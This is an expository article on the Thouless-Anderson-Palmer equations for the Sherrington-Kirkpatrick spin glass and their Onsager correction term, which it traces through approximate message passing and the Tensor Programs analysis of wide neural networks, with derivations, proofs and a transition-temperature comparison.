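# From the TAP equations and approximate message passing to the analysis of wide neural networks

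## Background: reusing one random matrix, in spin glasses and in neural networks

The Thouless-Anderson-Palmer (TAP) equations describe disordered magnets, approximate message passing is an algorithm that recovers a signal from a small number of measurements, and Tensor Programs is a theory of neural networks with very many neurons in each layer. All three deal with computations that multiply by the same large random matrix more than once. The easy way to analyse such a computation is to pretend that the matrix is new each time, because a new random matrix turns any vector into Gaussian noise. But from the second multiplication on, this can give a wrong answer, however large the matrix is. The analysis needs a correction term that physicists worked out in the 1970s, and that people working on signals and on neural networks later needed as well.

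### The first multiplication and the second

A Gaussian random matrix is a table of numbers in which every entry is an independent draw from a normal (or Gaussian) distribution with mean 0. Let $A$ be such a matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and let each entry have variance $1/n$. Multiply it by a fixed vector $x$. Coordinate $i$ of the product is

$$(Ax)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

a sum of $n$ independent terms with mean 0 and variances $x_j^2/n$. The variance of the sum is therefore $\|x\|^2/n$, the average squared coordinate of $x$. This is the reason for the choice of $1/n$: if the coordinates of $x$ are of size about 1, so are those of $Ax$, whatever $n$ is.

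With Gaussian entries the sum is exactly Gaussian. With other entries of the same mean and variance it is nearly Gaussian when $n$ is large, by the central limit theorem for sums of many small independent terms. Different coordinates of $Ax$ are independent because they use different rows of $A$. The distribution of $Ax$ depends on $x$ only through its length.

Two fixed vectors $x$ and $y$ are also easy to handle. The coordinates $(Ax)_i$ and $(Ay)_i$ are jointly Gaussian, with covariance equal to the inner product of $x$ and $y$ divided by $n$. So one can apply $A$ to many vectors that are independent of $A$, and a few inner products describe the results.

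The argument fails when the vector being multiplied by the matrix was itself computed using that matrix. Greg Yang, who developed Tensor Programs at Microsoft Research, gives a very small example in *Tensor Programs III* (2020). He takes a vector $v$ of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, forms $u = Av$, and then multiplies $u$ by the transpose $A^\top$, which is $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged.

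For comparison, suppose we multiply $u$ by a new matrix $B$, independent of $A$ and $v$, whose entries also have variance $1/n$. Conditional on $u$, the coordinates of $Bu$ are Gaussian with variance $\|u\|^2/n$, which is close to $\|v\|^2/n$ and therefore to 1. $Bu$ has no correlation with $v$.

With $A^\top$ in place of $B$, coordinate $i$ is a double sum, and one can separate the terms in which $k=i$ from the rest:

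$$(A^\top A v)_i \;=\; \sum_{j}\sum_{k} A_{ji}A_{jk}v_k \;=\; v_i\sum_{j} A_{ji}^2 \;+\; \sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq i} A_{ji}A_{jk}v_k .$$

The diagonal part is $v_i\sum_j A_{ji}^2$. Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel. Each has mean $1/n$ and there are $n$ of them, so their sum has mean 1, and its variance is $2/n$. As $n$ grows, the diagonal part therefore tends to $v_i$.

For the off-diagonal part, write $w_j = \sum_{k\neq i} A_{jk}v_k$, so that the double sum becomes $\sum_j A_{ji}w_j$. The vector $w$ uses every column of $A$ except column $i$, so it is independent of the entries $A_{ji}$ that multiply it. Given $w$, the sum is therefore Gaussian, as for a fixed vector, with mean 0 and variance $\|w\|^2/n$, which is close to 1. The sum does not involve $v_i$, so it is also independent of $v_i$. For two different coordinates $i$ and $i'$, the off-diagonal parts have covariance $v_iv_{i'}/n$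 given $v$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

Putting the parts together,

$$A^\top A v \;\approx\; v + g ,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, independent of $v$. (The sign $\approx$ compares the distributions of the coordinates. It does not mean that the difference of the two sides is a short vector.) Each coordinate has variance $1+1=2$, and its correlation with the matching coordinate of $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. The new matrix $B$ gave variance 1 and correlation 0. Nor is this an accident of small matrices. The exact variance for any $n$ is $2+1/n$, so at $n=100$ it is 2.01, and larger matrices bring it closer to 2, never to 1.

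The entry $A_{ji}$ carries $v_i$ into $u_j$, and the transpose uses the same entry to carry $u_j$ back to coordinate $i$. Each such path contributes about $1/n$, but there are $n$ of them and their contributions all have the same sign, so the sum is of order one.

The transpose matters here because if one multiplies $u$ by $A$ again instead of $A^\top$, the entry that leads from $u_j$ back to coordinate $i$ is $A_{ij}$, which is independent of $A_{ji}$ unless $i=j$. The contributions that return to coordinate $i$ then cancel on average, and in the limit $AAv$ has variance 1 and no correlation with $v$, as with a new matrix. A symmetric matrix is its own transpose, so in that case $AAv$ is correlated with $v$. The matrices in spin glasses are symmetric, and in neural networks the transpose enters through the computation of gradients.

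### Spins, couplings and temperature

In an ordinary magnet the atoms sit on a regular lattice and their magnetic moments tend to line up. From the 1970s physicists also studied alloys whose magnetic atoms sit at random positions, and modelled the forces between them as random numbers. The model has $n$ spins, variables $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ that each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and a random coupling $g_{ij}$ for each interacting pair. A positive coupling favours equal spins and a negative one favours opposite spins. Often no assignment of values satisfies every coupling. *Lectures on Spin Glasses* (Bolthausen, 2023) gives the example of four spins around a square with three positive couplings and one negative.

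At a given temperature the system does not settle on one configuration. It visits all of them, with probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + h\sum_i \sigma_i\Big).$$

Here $\beta\geq 0$ is the inverse temperature, and $h$ is the external field, which pulls every spin equally towards $+1$ if it is positive. The magnetisation $m_i$ is the average value of spin $i$ under these probabilities. At $\beta=0$, which is infinite temperature, the couplings have no effect, so the spins are independent and $m_i=\tanh h$ for every $i$. At large $\beta$, almost all the probability lies on configurations that satisfy the couplings about as well as possible. When $\beta>0$, finding the magnetisations is the hard part of the theory.

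In *Solvable model of a spin-glass* (1975), the physicists David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified version, the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model, in which every spin interacts with every other, however far apart, through an independent Gaussian coupling. If the couplings have variance $1/n$ and the other spins are held fixed, the total force on spin $i$ from the others is $\sum_j g_{ij}\sigma_j$, which is Gaussian with variance $(n-1)/n$. Bolthausen points out that this keeps the influence of all the other spins on a single one at order 1, so neither the couplings nor the field dominates as $n$ grows.

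Holding the other spins fixed is the same simplification as holding $x$ fixed in $Ax$. We want $\sum_j g_{ij}m_j$, but the magnetisation $m_j$ depends on all the couplings, including $g_{ij}$. Spin $i$ affects spin $j$ through $g_{ij}$, and $j$ affects $i$ through the same coupling. In *An iterative construction of solutions of the TAP equations*, Bolthausen (2012) explains that the correction remains because $\sum_j g_{ij}^2 \approx 1$, which is the diagonal sum in the worked example. In the TAP equations, this correction is called the Onsager term.

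Compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has coordinates, starts from nearly the same product. The measurements are $y = Ax_0$, where $x_0$ is a signal with mostly zero coordinates and $A$ now has more columns than rows. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009), in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, begin by computing $A^\top y = A^\top A x_0$, which is $x_0$ plus noise that behaves like independent Gaussian numbers. Here the returning part is useful because it is the signal. The difficulty arises in the next round, when the algorithm applies $A$ and $A^\top$ to an estimate that already depends on $A$. Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, compare this with an imaginary procedure that draws a new matrix in every round. Treating the noise as independent Gaussian numbers is correct for that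 procedure but fails with one fixed matrix and no correction, even in the limit of infinite size.

### Networks, forward and backward

A feedforward neural network computes its output by alternating two operations, multiplication by a matrix and a function applied to each coordinate separately. For an input vector $\xi$ the steps are

$$h^1 = W^1\xi,\qquad x^l = \varphi(h^l),\qquad h^{l+1} = W^{l+1}x^l ,$$

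for layers $l = 1,\dots,L$, and the output is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the last vector $x^L$. The function $\varphi$ is fixed in advance and is not a straight line; $\tanh$ is a common example. The entries of the matrices $W^l$ are the weights, the numbers that training will adjust. Each coordinate of $x^l$ is one neuron, and the number of neurons in a hidden layer, a layer between input and output, is the width $n$. Computing the output from the input in this order is the forward pass.

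Neural network weights are usually initialized at random. The matrices between hidden layers are then $n \times n$ Gaussian random matrices, and variance $1/n$ is again the natural scale. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that early work on wide networks derived this scaling by requiring that the inputs to hidden neurons neither vanish nor explode with width, and that it agrees with a 1998 rule practitioners already used. With variance 1, a single multiplication would enlarge the numbers by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 at width 10,000.

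In the forward pass of such a network, each matrix appears once and multiplies a vector that depends only on the matrices before it, so the fixed-vector argument applies one layer at a time. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, uses this argument to follow two inputs through a network together, tracking only the variances and the covariance at each layer.

Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error on examples. To know in which direction to change them one needs the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes it by the chain rule, from the last layer to the first. Write $dx^l$ for the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the coordinates of $x^l$. Then

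$$dx^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top\big(dx^l\odot\varphi'(W^l x^{l-1})\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate and $\varphi'$ is the derivative of $\varphi$. This is the backward pass. The matrix $W^l$ stands inside the bracket and its transpose outside, so the backward pass multiplies a vector that depends on $W^l$ by the transpose of $W^l$. The pattern is that of $A^\top A v$, with a nonlinear function in between.

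This dependence affects the result in some cases but not in others. Yang proves in *Tensor Programs II* that, when computing gradients at random initialization, we can treat the transpose as an independent matrix if the output weights have mean 0, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. The paper also gives an example of a network that violates this condition and for which treating the transpose as independent gives the wrong result. Training adds further dependence. Each step of gradient descent changes $W^l$ by an amount built from $x^{l-1}$ and the backward vectors, and the next forward pass again applies the original random weights, now to vectors that depend on those weights and their transposes.

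### Why the limit of large size

The results on all these systems concern the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, although real magnets and networks are finite. Simon and colleagues justify this by analogy with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which still describes a real parcel of gas well. Modern networks have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a theory that followed each of them would be hopeless. In the limit of large width, one can instead describe the neurons of a layer by the distribution of their values.

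The same simplification appears in the worked example. The sum $\sum_j A_{ji}^2$ is random, with typical fluctuations of $\sqrt{2/n}$ around 1, which is 0.45 at $n=10$ and 0.014 at $n=10{,}000$. Averages over many coordinates, like this one, become constants as $n \to \infty$, so one can replace a calculation with $n^2$ random numbers by one with a few fixed numbers. The Gaussian noise in each coordinate stays random, but its variance is predictable.

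For neural networks, the infinite-width limit is not unique. Simon and colleagues describe two. If the last layer's weights shrink with width as $n^{-1/2}$, the hidden layers barely change during training, but if they shrink as $n^{-1}$, the hidden layers do change. A statement about infinitely wide networks is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the weights scale.

### Chronology

This line of work begins with *Solution of 'solvable model of a spin glass'* (Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, 1977), which treated the SK model by a method that accounts for the back-reaction. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari published approximate message passing in 2009. Bayati and Montanari posted a proof of its main prediction in 2010 and published it in 2011. Their proof uses Gaussian conditioning, a technique that Bolthausen had devised for the TAP equations. It describes how much of a random matrix is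 still random once some products with it are known.

Yang extended the analysis to neural networks in a long manuscript, *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019), which he then rewrote as the first papers of the Tensor Programs series. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) contains the general form of the series' central result, the Master Theorem, which describes the distribution of every vector that a wide network computes. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) covers tuning the training settings of a small network and transferring them to a large one.

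## The Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for a spin glass (1977)

In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model, the Gibbs measure gives each configuration of the $n$ spins a probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j+h\sum_i\sigma_i$. The couplings $g_{ij}$ have variance $1/n$ and form a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal. Angle brackets denote averages under the Gibbs measure with the couplings held fixed, so the magnetisation of spin $i$ is $m_i=\langle\sigma_i\rangle$. Computing $m_i$ directly requires summing $2^n$ terms, about $10^{30}$ for 100 spins. The TAP equations replace this sum with $n$ equations in the $n$ unknown magnetisations.

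### The naive equation and the corrected one

Hold every spin except $i$ fixed. The part of the exponent that contains $\sigma_i$ is $\sigma_i(h+\beta\ell_i)$, where $\ell_i=\sum_j g_{ij}\sigma_j$ is the local field at $i$. The average of $\sigma_i$ given the other spins is therefore $\tanh(h+\beta\ell_i)$, and averaging over the others gives an exact identity, $m_i=\langle\tanh(h+\beta\ell_i)\rangle$. The naive mean-field equation moves the average inside the $\tanh$:

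$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_j g_{ij}m_j\Big).$$

For an ordinary magnet in which every coupling equals the same positive number divided by $n$, this is fine. The local field is then proportional to the average of $n$ spins and hardly fluctuates when $n$ is large. In the SK model the couplings are much larger, of order $1/\sqrt n$, and have random signs. As Chatterjee (2007), in *Spin glasses and Stein's method*, points out, the local field is then unlikely to concentrate near its mean, and the average cannot simply move inside. The discovery of Thouless, Anderson and Palmer was that it can move inside at the price of one extra term:

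$$m_i=\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_j g_{ij}m_j-\beta^2(1-q)\,m_i\Big),\qquad q=\mathbb E\tanh^2\big(h+\beta\sqrt q\,z\big),$$

with $z$ a standard Gaussian number. The subtracted quantity $\beta^2(1-q)m_i$ is the Onsager term. The number $q$ is the average of $m_i^2$ over all the spins, and the second equation determines it without reference to any particular set of couplings. It has one positive solution when $h\neq0$. When $h=0$ and $\beta\le1$ the only solution is $q=0$. At $\beta=h=0.5$, for example, $q$ is about 0.23 and the Onsager term is about $0.19\,m_i$. Some authors put the sample's own average $\frac1n\sum_i m_i^2$ in place of the fixed point, which makes no difference at high temperature in the limit of large $n$.

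The equations hold only approximately at finite $n$, with an error that should vanish as $n$ grows. In 1977 Thouless, Anderson and Palmer called their technique "probably exact" for infinite-range interactions. They reported that it agreed with Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution at and above the transition temperature and differed from it below.

### Removing a spin and putting it back

Bolthausen's *The Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equation in spin glass theory* and Parisi's *Mean field theory of spin glasses* (2007) both derive the Onsager term using the cavity method, which compares the system with a copy that lacks one spin.

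Removing spin $i$ and its couplings leaves $n-1$ spins with their own Gibbs measure. We write $\langle\cdot\rangle^{(i)}$ for averages under this measure and $m_j^{(i)}$ for the magnetisations. These cavity magnetisations are independent of $g_{i1},\dots,g_{in}$, because the smaller system does not contain those couplings.

Now put the spin back. Summing over its two values gives

$$m_i=\frac{\langle\sinh(h+\beta\ell_i)\rangle^{(i)}}{\langle\cosh(h+\beta\ell_i)\rangle^{(i)}},$$

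which is still exact. Suppose that the spins of the reduced system are nearly independent of one another, as one expects at high temperature. Then $\ell_i$ is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is close to Gaussian, with mean $\sum_j g_{ij}m_j^{(i)}$ and some variance $\gamma^2$. The average of $e^{\pm\beta\ell_i}$ is the exponential of $\pm\beta$ times the mean, multiplied by $e^{\beta^2\gamma^2/2}$. This last factor appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels, which leaves

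$$m_i\approx\tanh\Big(h+\beta\sum_j g_{ij}m_j^{(i)}\Big).$$

This is the cavity equation, which looks like the naive equation but needs no correction. The couplings $g_{ij}$ are independent of the numbers they multiply, so the sum is Gaussian with variance close to $q$. Squaring both sides and averaging then gives the fixed-point equation for $q$.

The trouble is that the right-hand side involves a different reduced system for every $i$, so the $n$ equations do not form a closed set. To close them one has to write $m_j^{(i)}$ in terms of $m_j$. When spin $i$ returns, it adds a field $\beta g_{ij}\sigma_i$ to its neighbour $j$, with average $\beta g_{ij}m_i$. A magnetisation responds to a small field on its own spin at the rate $1-m_j^2$, the derivative of $\tanh$. To first order, then,

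$$m_j\approx m_j^{(i)}+\beta g_{ij}\,m_i\,(1-m_j^2).$$

Each neighbour moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, about a hundredth when $n=10{,}000$. Substituting this into the cavity field gives

$$\sum_j g_{ij}m_j^{(i)}\approx\sum_j g_{ij}m_j-\beta m_i\sum_j g_{ij}^2\,(1-m_j^2).$$

The coupling $g_{ij}$ now appears squared because it carries both the influence of $i$ on $j$ and that of $j$ on $i$. As in the product $A^\top Av$ in the background section, the squares cannot cancel, and $\sum_j g_{ij}^2\approx1$. Because the weights $1-m_j^2$ hardly depend on any single coupling, the last sum tends to $1-q$ by the law of large numbers. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives the Onsager term, $\beta^2(1-q)m_i$.

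In the ordinary magnet, each coupling is a constant divided by $n$, so the sum of the squared couplings is of order $1/n$, and the same derivation gives the naive equation.

Spin $i$ also influences $j$ indirectly, by shifting a third spin $k$ that is correlated with $j$. These indirect effects contribute terms in $g_{ij}g_{ik}$, which have random signs and cancel in the sum over $j$ and $k$. This leaves only the terms where $i$ shifts $j$ directly and $j$ acts back on $i$.

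The Onsager term can also be derived without removing a spin. Gufler, Schertzer and Schmidt (2023), in *AMP algorithms and Stein's method*, use the identity $\mathbb E[g f(g)]=\frac1n\mathbb E[f'(g)]$ for a Gaussian number $g$ of variance $1/n$. Applying it to each product $g_{ij}m_j$, they find that the mean of the naive field $\beta\sum_j g_{ij}m_j$ equals the mean of $\beta^2(1-q)m_i$ plus a remainder, which they show is small for the iterates of their algorithm. In this derivation, subtracting the Onsager term recentres the field.

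Chatterjee shows that, under the full Gibbs measure, the local field $\ell_i$ is approximately distributed as a mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance $1-q$. Their centres are $r_i+\beta(1-q)$ when $\sigma_i=+1$ and $r_i-\beta(1-q)$ when $\sigma_i=-1$, where $r_i=\sum_j g_{ij}m_j-\beta(1-q)m_i$ is the cavity field. The centre depends on $\sigma_i$ because spin $i$ influences its neighbours, which shifts the field they exert on it in the direction of $\sigma_i$. When $h=0$ and $\beta<1$, the two Gaussians have variance 1 and centres $\pm\beta$. For a mixture of this form, the average of $\tanh(h+\beta\ell_i)$, which equals $m_i$, is exactly $\tanh(h+\beta r_i)$, and this gives the TAP equation.

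### Plefka's expansion of the free energy

Thouless, Anderson and Palmer also gave a free energy as a function of the $n$ magnetisations. Its stationary points solve their equations. According to Gayrard's *Emergence of near-TAP free energy functional in the SK model* (2023), they presented it as a "fait accompli", based on an unpublished expansion in diagrams. In 1982 T. Plefka found a systematic way to derive it.

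He fixed the magnetisations and expanded in the strength of the couplings. Multiply every coupling by a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and add a separate field $\lambda_i$ on each spin, adjusted as $\alpha$ changes so that the average of $\sigma_i$ remains $m_i$. The function to expand is

$$A(\alpha)=\log\sum_\sigma\exp\Big(\alpha\beta\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j+\sum_i\lambda_i(\sigma_i-m_i)\Big).$$

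At $\alpha=0$ the spins are independent, and $A(0)$ is the sum of their entropies, $-\sum_i I(m_i)$, with $I(m)=\frac{1+m}2\log\frac{1+m}2+\frac{1-m}2\log\frac{1-m}2$. The first-order term is the average energy of independent spins, $\beta\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}m_im_j$. If we keep only these two terms, the stationary points satisfy the naive equation.

The second-order term is half the variance of the coupling part of the exponent, after the adjusted fields have removed everything linear in the spins. What remains is $\beta\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}(\sigma_i-m_i)(\sigma_j-m_j)$. For independent spins the terms of this sum are uncorrelated, so half the variance is

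$$\frac{\beta^2}2\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}^2(1-m_i^2)(1-m_j^2)\approx\frac{n\beta^2}4(1-q)^2,$$

where $q$ is now the average of $m_i^2$. This is of order $n$, as large as the energy itself, again because the squared couplings cannot cancel. The third-order terms involve products such as $g_{ij}g_{jk}g_{ki}$ around a triangle of spins. These have random signs and stay of order 1 in total, which is negligible next to $n$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and adding the external field gives the TAP free energy,

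$$F(m)=\beta\sum_{i<j}g_{ij}m_im_j+h\sum_i m_i+\frac{n\beta^2}4(1-q)^2-\sum_i I(m_i).$$

The derivative of the third term with respect to $m_i$ is $-\beta^2(1-q)m_i$. The derivative of $I$ is the inverse of $\tanh$, so setting the whole derivative to zero reproduces the TAP equations.

An expansion is only as good as its convergence, and Plefka found that his requires

$$\frac{\beta^2}n\sum_{i=1}^n(1-m_i^2)^2<1.$$

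Plefka's condition matters because choosing a solution by its free energy alone can give an impossible answer. Parisi notes that at $h=0$ the solution $m=0$ has an energy per spin of $-\beta/2$, which falls without limit as the temperature goes to zero. At $\beta=2$ it is $-1$, but no configuration of a large SK system has an energy per spin below about $-0.763$. Montanari (2026) quotes this bound in *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*, from numerical evaluation of an exact formula. At $m=0$ Plefka's condition reduces to $\beta<1$, so as the temperature falls, it rules out this solution well before the energy becomes impossible.

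*The TAP-Plefka variational principle for the spherical SK model* (2018) describes Plefka's condition as believed necessary but not known to be sufficient. Plefka also derived a second criterion, $2\beta^2\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(m_i^2-m_i^4)<1$, which he himself calls controversial (Plefka, 2020). Gayrard wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet made the expansion rigorous.

### The transition temperature with and without the Onsager term

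The simplest test of the Onsager term is to find the temperature at which each set of equations first allows the spins to freeze, meaning that they have nonzero magnetisations with no external field.

Set $h=0$. Then $m=0$ solves both the naive equation and the TAP equations. Near $m=0$ we can replace $\tanh x$ by $x$ and drop $q$, which is quadratic in the magnetisations. Writing $g$ for the matrix of couplings, the two equations become

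$$m=\beta\,g\,m\qquad\text{(naive)},\qquad\qquad m=\beta\,g\,m-\beta^2m\qquad\text{(TAP)}.$$

If $m$ points along an eigenvector of $g$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the right-hand side multiplies it by $\beta\lambda$ in the naive case and by $\beta\lambda-\beta^2$ in the TAP case. A small nonzero solution can branch off from $m=0$ only where this factor equals 1. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the factor first reaches 1 for the largest eigenvalue, which for this matrix tends to 2 as $n$ grows.

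| $\beta$ | Factor in the naive equation, $2\beta$ | Factor in the TAP equations, $2\beta-\beta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The naive equation puts the transition at $\beta=0.5$. For the TAP equations the condition is $1+\beta^2=2\beta$, or $(1-\beta)^2=0$, which gives $\beta=1$, the critical value in the SK model. Without the Onsager term, the predicted transition temperature is therefore too high by a factor of two. This error does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the eigenvalue 2 and the coefficient $\beta^2$ do not shrink either.

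The last row of the table shows a problem with the TAP equations. The TAP factor reaches 1 at $\beta=1$ and then falls again, so in the linearised equations $m=0$ stays formally stable at every temperature. Plefka stresses this in *Modified TAP equations for the SK spin glass*, and attributes the breakdown of the original equations beyond $\beta=1$ solely to an inconsistency. The derivation assumes that the average response of a magnetisation to a field on its own spin is $\beta(1-q)$ (in units where the field carries a factor $\beta$), but past the convergence condition the equations no longer reproduce this value. Plefka therefore kept the average response as an unknown and solved for it along with the magnetisations. His modified equations coincide with the originals wherever the condition holds, and they make $m=0$ unstable below the transition temperature.

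*Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (2016) applies the same calculation to the Hopfield model, a network of two-valued units whose couplings store random patterns. The largest eigenvalue and the correction term both differ in this model, but together they give the transition temperature $1+\sqrt\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of patterns per unit. The replica method gives the same temperature.

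Some physicists have studied the naive equations because they are easier to solve numerically. *Against temperature chaos in naive Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations* notes that they are the exact mean-field equations of a generalised SK model, whose low-temperature phase looks very similar to that of SK.

### Proofs at high temperature

A proof of the TAP equations has to show that the true magnetisations, the averages of the spins under the Gibbs measure, satisfy the equations up to a small error. Proofs usually rely on the overlap, which is the average over all sites of the product of the spins in two configurations drawn independently from the same Gibbs measure. At high temperature the overlap is close to the constant $q$ with high probability. This implies that small groups of spins are nearly independent, as the cavity derivation assumes.

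The mathematician Michel Talagrand gave the first proof in a 2003 book. He made the removal of a spin rigorous and bounded the mean squared error for a single spin by a constant over $n$. He later proved that all $n$ equations hold at once. Instead of removing a spin, Chatterjee used Stein's method, which recognises a probability distribution by an identity that only that distribution satisfies. Integrating by parts over the Gaussian couplings produces the identity for the mixture of two Gaussians, so the calculation both finds the distribution of the local field and proves that it is correct. His error bound is weaker, of order $1/\sqrt n$.

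In *Dynamical Approach to the TAP Equations for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model*, Adhikari, Brennecke and colleagues (2021) replace each coupling with a Brownian motion, a continuous random path that starts at 0 and gains variance at rate $1/n$. At time $t=\beta^2$ the system is the SK model at inverse temperature $\beta$. They track how the magnetisations change as the couplings between one spin and the rest switch on, and show that correlations between pairs of spins remain small. They use this to derive the cavity equation and the TAP equations for $\beta^2<\log2$ ($\beta$ below about 0.83), each with mean squared error at most a constant over $n$. Talagrand had proved a similar bound on the cavity equation for $\beta<0.5$.

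They also compute the size of the correlations. With no external field, $n$ times the mean squared correlation of two spins tends to $\beta^2/(1-\beta^2)$, which is 0.33 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.78 at $\beta=0.8$. The formula diverges at $\beta=1$, where the spins stop being nearly independent and the cavity derivation is no longer justified. With a field, the denominator becomes $1-\beta^2\,\mathbb E\cosh^{-4}(h+\beta\sqrt q\,z)$. Since $1-\tanh^2=1/\cosh^2$, this vanishes exactly where Plefka's condition fails. Physicists expect the equations to hold all the way up to this boundary, the de Almeida-Thouless line. Adhikari and colleagues called it an open problem to show that the overlap concentrates throughout that region.

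The TAP equations have also been proved for couplings that are not independent. Parisi and Potters derived a different set of TAP equations in the 1990s for random matrices whose distribution does not change under rotations, and Fan, Li and Sen (2022) prove them at sufficiently high temperature in *TAP equations for orthogonally invariant spin glasses at high temperature*. The equations are now also used as a tool in other proofs. *Sampling from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality* (2026) uses their residual, the amount by which the true magnetisations fail to solve them.

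### Many solutions at low temperature

Below the transition temperature, the TAP equations have many solutions, which creates a difficulty for the cavity derivation. The derivation compares a system of $n$ spins with one of $n-1$, and Parisi points out that this makes sense only if the solutions of the two systems correspond one to one. This correspondence is natural when the number of solutions is small and fixed, as in an ordinary magnet, but it can fail here.

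Assuming that the TAP equations have a single solution gives the answer that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick found in 1975. Its entropy at zero temperature is about $-0.17$ per spin, which is impossible because a system with finitely many configurations cannot have negative entropy. Its energy at zero temperature is $-0.798$ per spin, while simulations at the time gave $-0.765\pm0.01$.

The accepted picture is that the Gibbs measure splits into many pieces, called pure states. Within one pure state the spins are again nearly independent, and their magnetisations solve the TAP equations. The overall magnetisations are weighted averages of these solutions over the states, and in general do not solve the equations themselves. For example, when $h=0$, flipping every spin leaves the probability of a configuration unchanged, so the overall magnetisation of every spin is exactly zero at any temperature,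 although the magnetisations inside a single state are not zero.

Auffinger and Jagannath proved a version of this picture in *Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations for generic p-spin glasses* (2016). Their models include interactions among three or more spins as well as pairwise couplings. A model is "generic" if it has enough of these orders for the corresponding powers of the overlap to approximate every continuous function. Assuming also that two configurations reach their largest possible overlap with positive probability, Auffinger and Jagannath split the set of configurations into clusters. Two draws from the same cluster have overlap close to a fixed value $q_*$, and draws from different clusters have a smaller overlap. For any given spin, the magnetisation computed within a cluster then satisfies a TAP equation, simultaneously for all clusters. For pairwise couplings, the Onsager coefficient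 in their equation would be $\beta^2(1-q_*)$, which is the familiar coefficient with $q$ replaced by the overlap within a cluster.

The theorem covers one spin at a time, but the prediction is for all spins together. It also does not cover the SK model, which is not generic because it has only pairwise interactions. Auffinger and Jagannath knew of no proof for the SK model at low temperature.

*The Legendre structure of the TAP complexity for the Ising spin glass* (2026) traces the counting of solutions of the original TAP equations to work by the physicists Bray and Moore in 1980 and 1981. It also points out that these equations describe the overlaps between states by the single number $q$, which leaves the counting calculation underdetermined. Chen, Panchenko and Subag introduced a generalised TAP free energy that instead uses a whole distribution of overlaps and fixes it by a variational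 principle.

Some solutions are only marginally stable, so a slight change can destroy them. A simple iteration may find only some of the solutions, often the marginal ones. Plefka illustrated this behavior numerically with a single sample of 100 spins, with couplings $\pm1/\sqrt n$ and no field. He cooled it from temperature 1 to 0.01 in steps of 0.01, solving his modified equations at each step, starting from the previous solution. The solution changed smoothly except at temperatures 0.551 and 0.078, where it disappeared and the system jumped to another one with lower free energy. On slow reheating, the system did not retrace the same path near the jumps.

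## Bolthausen's iteration and the Gaussian conditioning argument

The TAP equations define the magnetisations only implicitly, because the vector $m$ stands on both sides:

$$m=\tanh\big(h+\beta\,gm-\beta^2(1-q)\,m\big).$$

Here $g$ is the symmetric matrix of couplings and $\tanh$ acts on each coordinate. A solution is a fixed point of the map on the right, so the natural way to look for one is to iterate the map from an initial guess. At each step, one has to decide which past iterate to use in the Onsager term. Bolthausen found a rule that works and devised Gaussian conditioning to prove it. His argument circulated in 2009, he posted the paper in January 2012, and a journal published it in 2014.

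### Which iterate belongs in the Onsager term

The simplest rule, using the latest iterate $m^{(k)}$ in both places, fails even at temperatures where the equations have only one solution. Take $h=0$ and $\beta<1$, so that $q=0$ and the solution is $m=0$, and start close to it. As in the linearised TAP equations, each step then multiplies the component of $m^{(k)}$ along an eigenvector of $g$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\beta\lambda-\beta^2$. The eigenvalues of $g$ fill the interval from $-2$ to $2$. At $\lambda=-2$ the factor is $-(2\beta+\beta^2)$, whose size exceeds 1 when $\beta>\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$. At $\beta=0.5$ it is $-1.25$, so the iterates oscillate with growing amplitude.

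Bolthausen's scheme starts from $m^{(0)}=0$ and $m^{(1)}=\sqrt q\,\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and continues with

$$m^{(k+1)}=\tanh\big(h+\beta\,gm^{(k)}-\beta^2(1-q)\,m^{(k-1)}\big).$$

The Onsager term contains the iterate from one step earlier because it has to remove the influence that a spin exerts on itself through its neighbours, and this influence takes time to return. The value $m_i^{(k-1)}$ shifts the neighbours' values at step $k$, and the next multiplication by $g$ carries the shift back to spin $i$.

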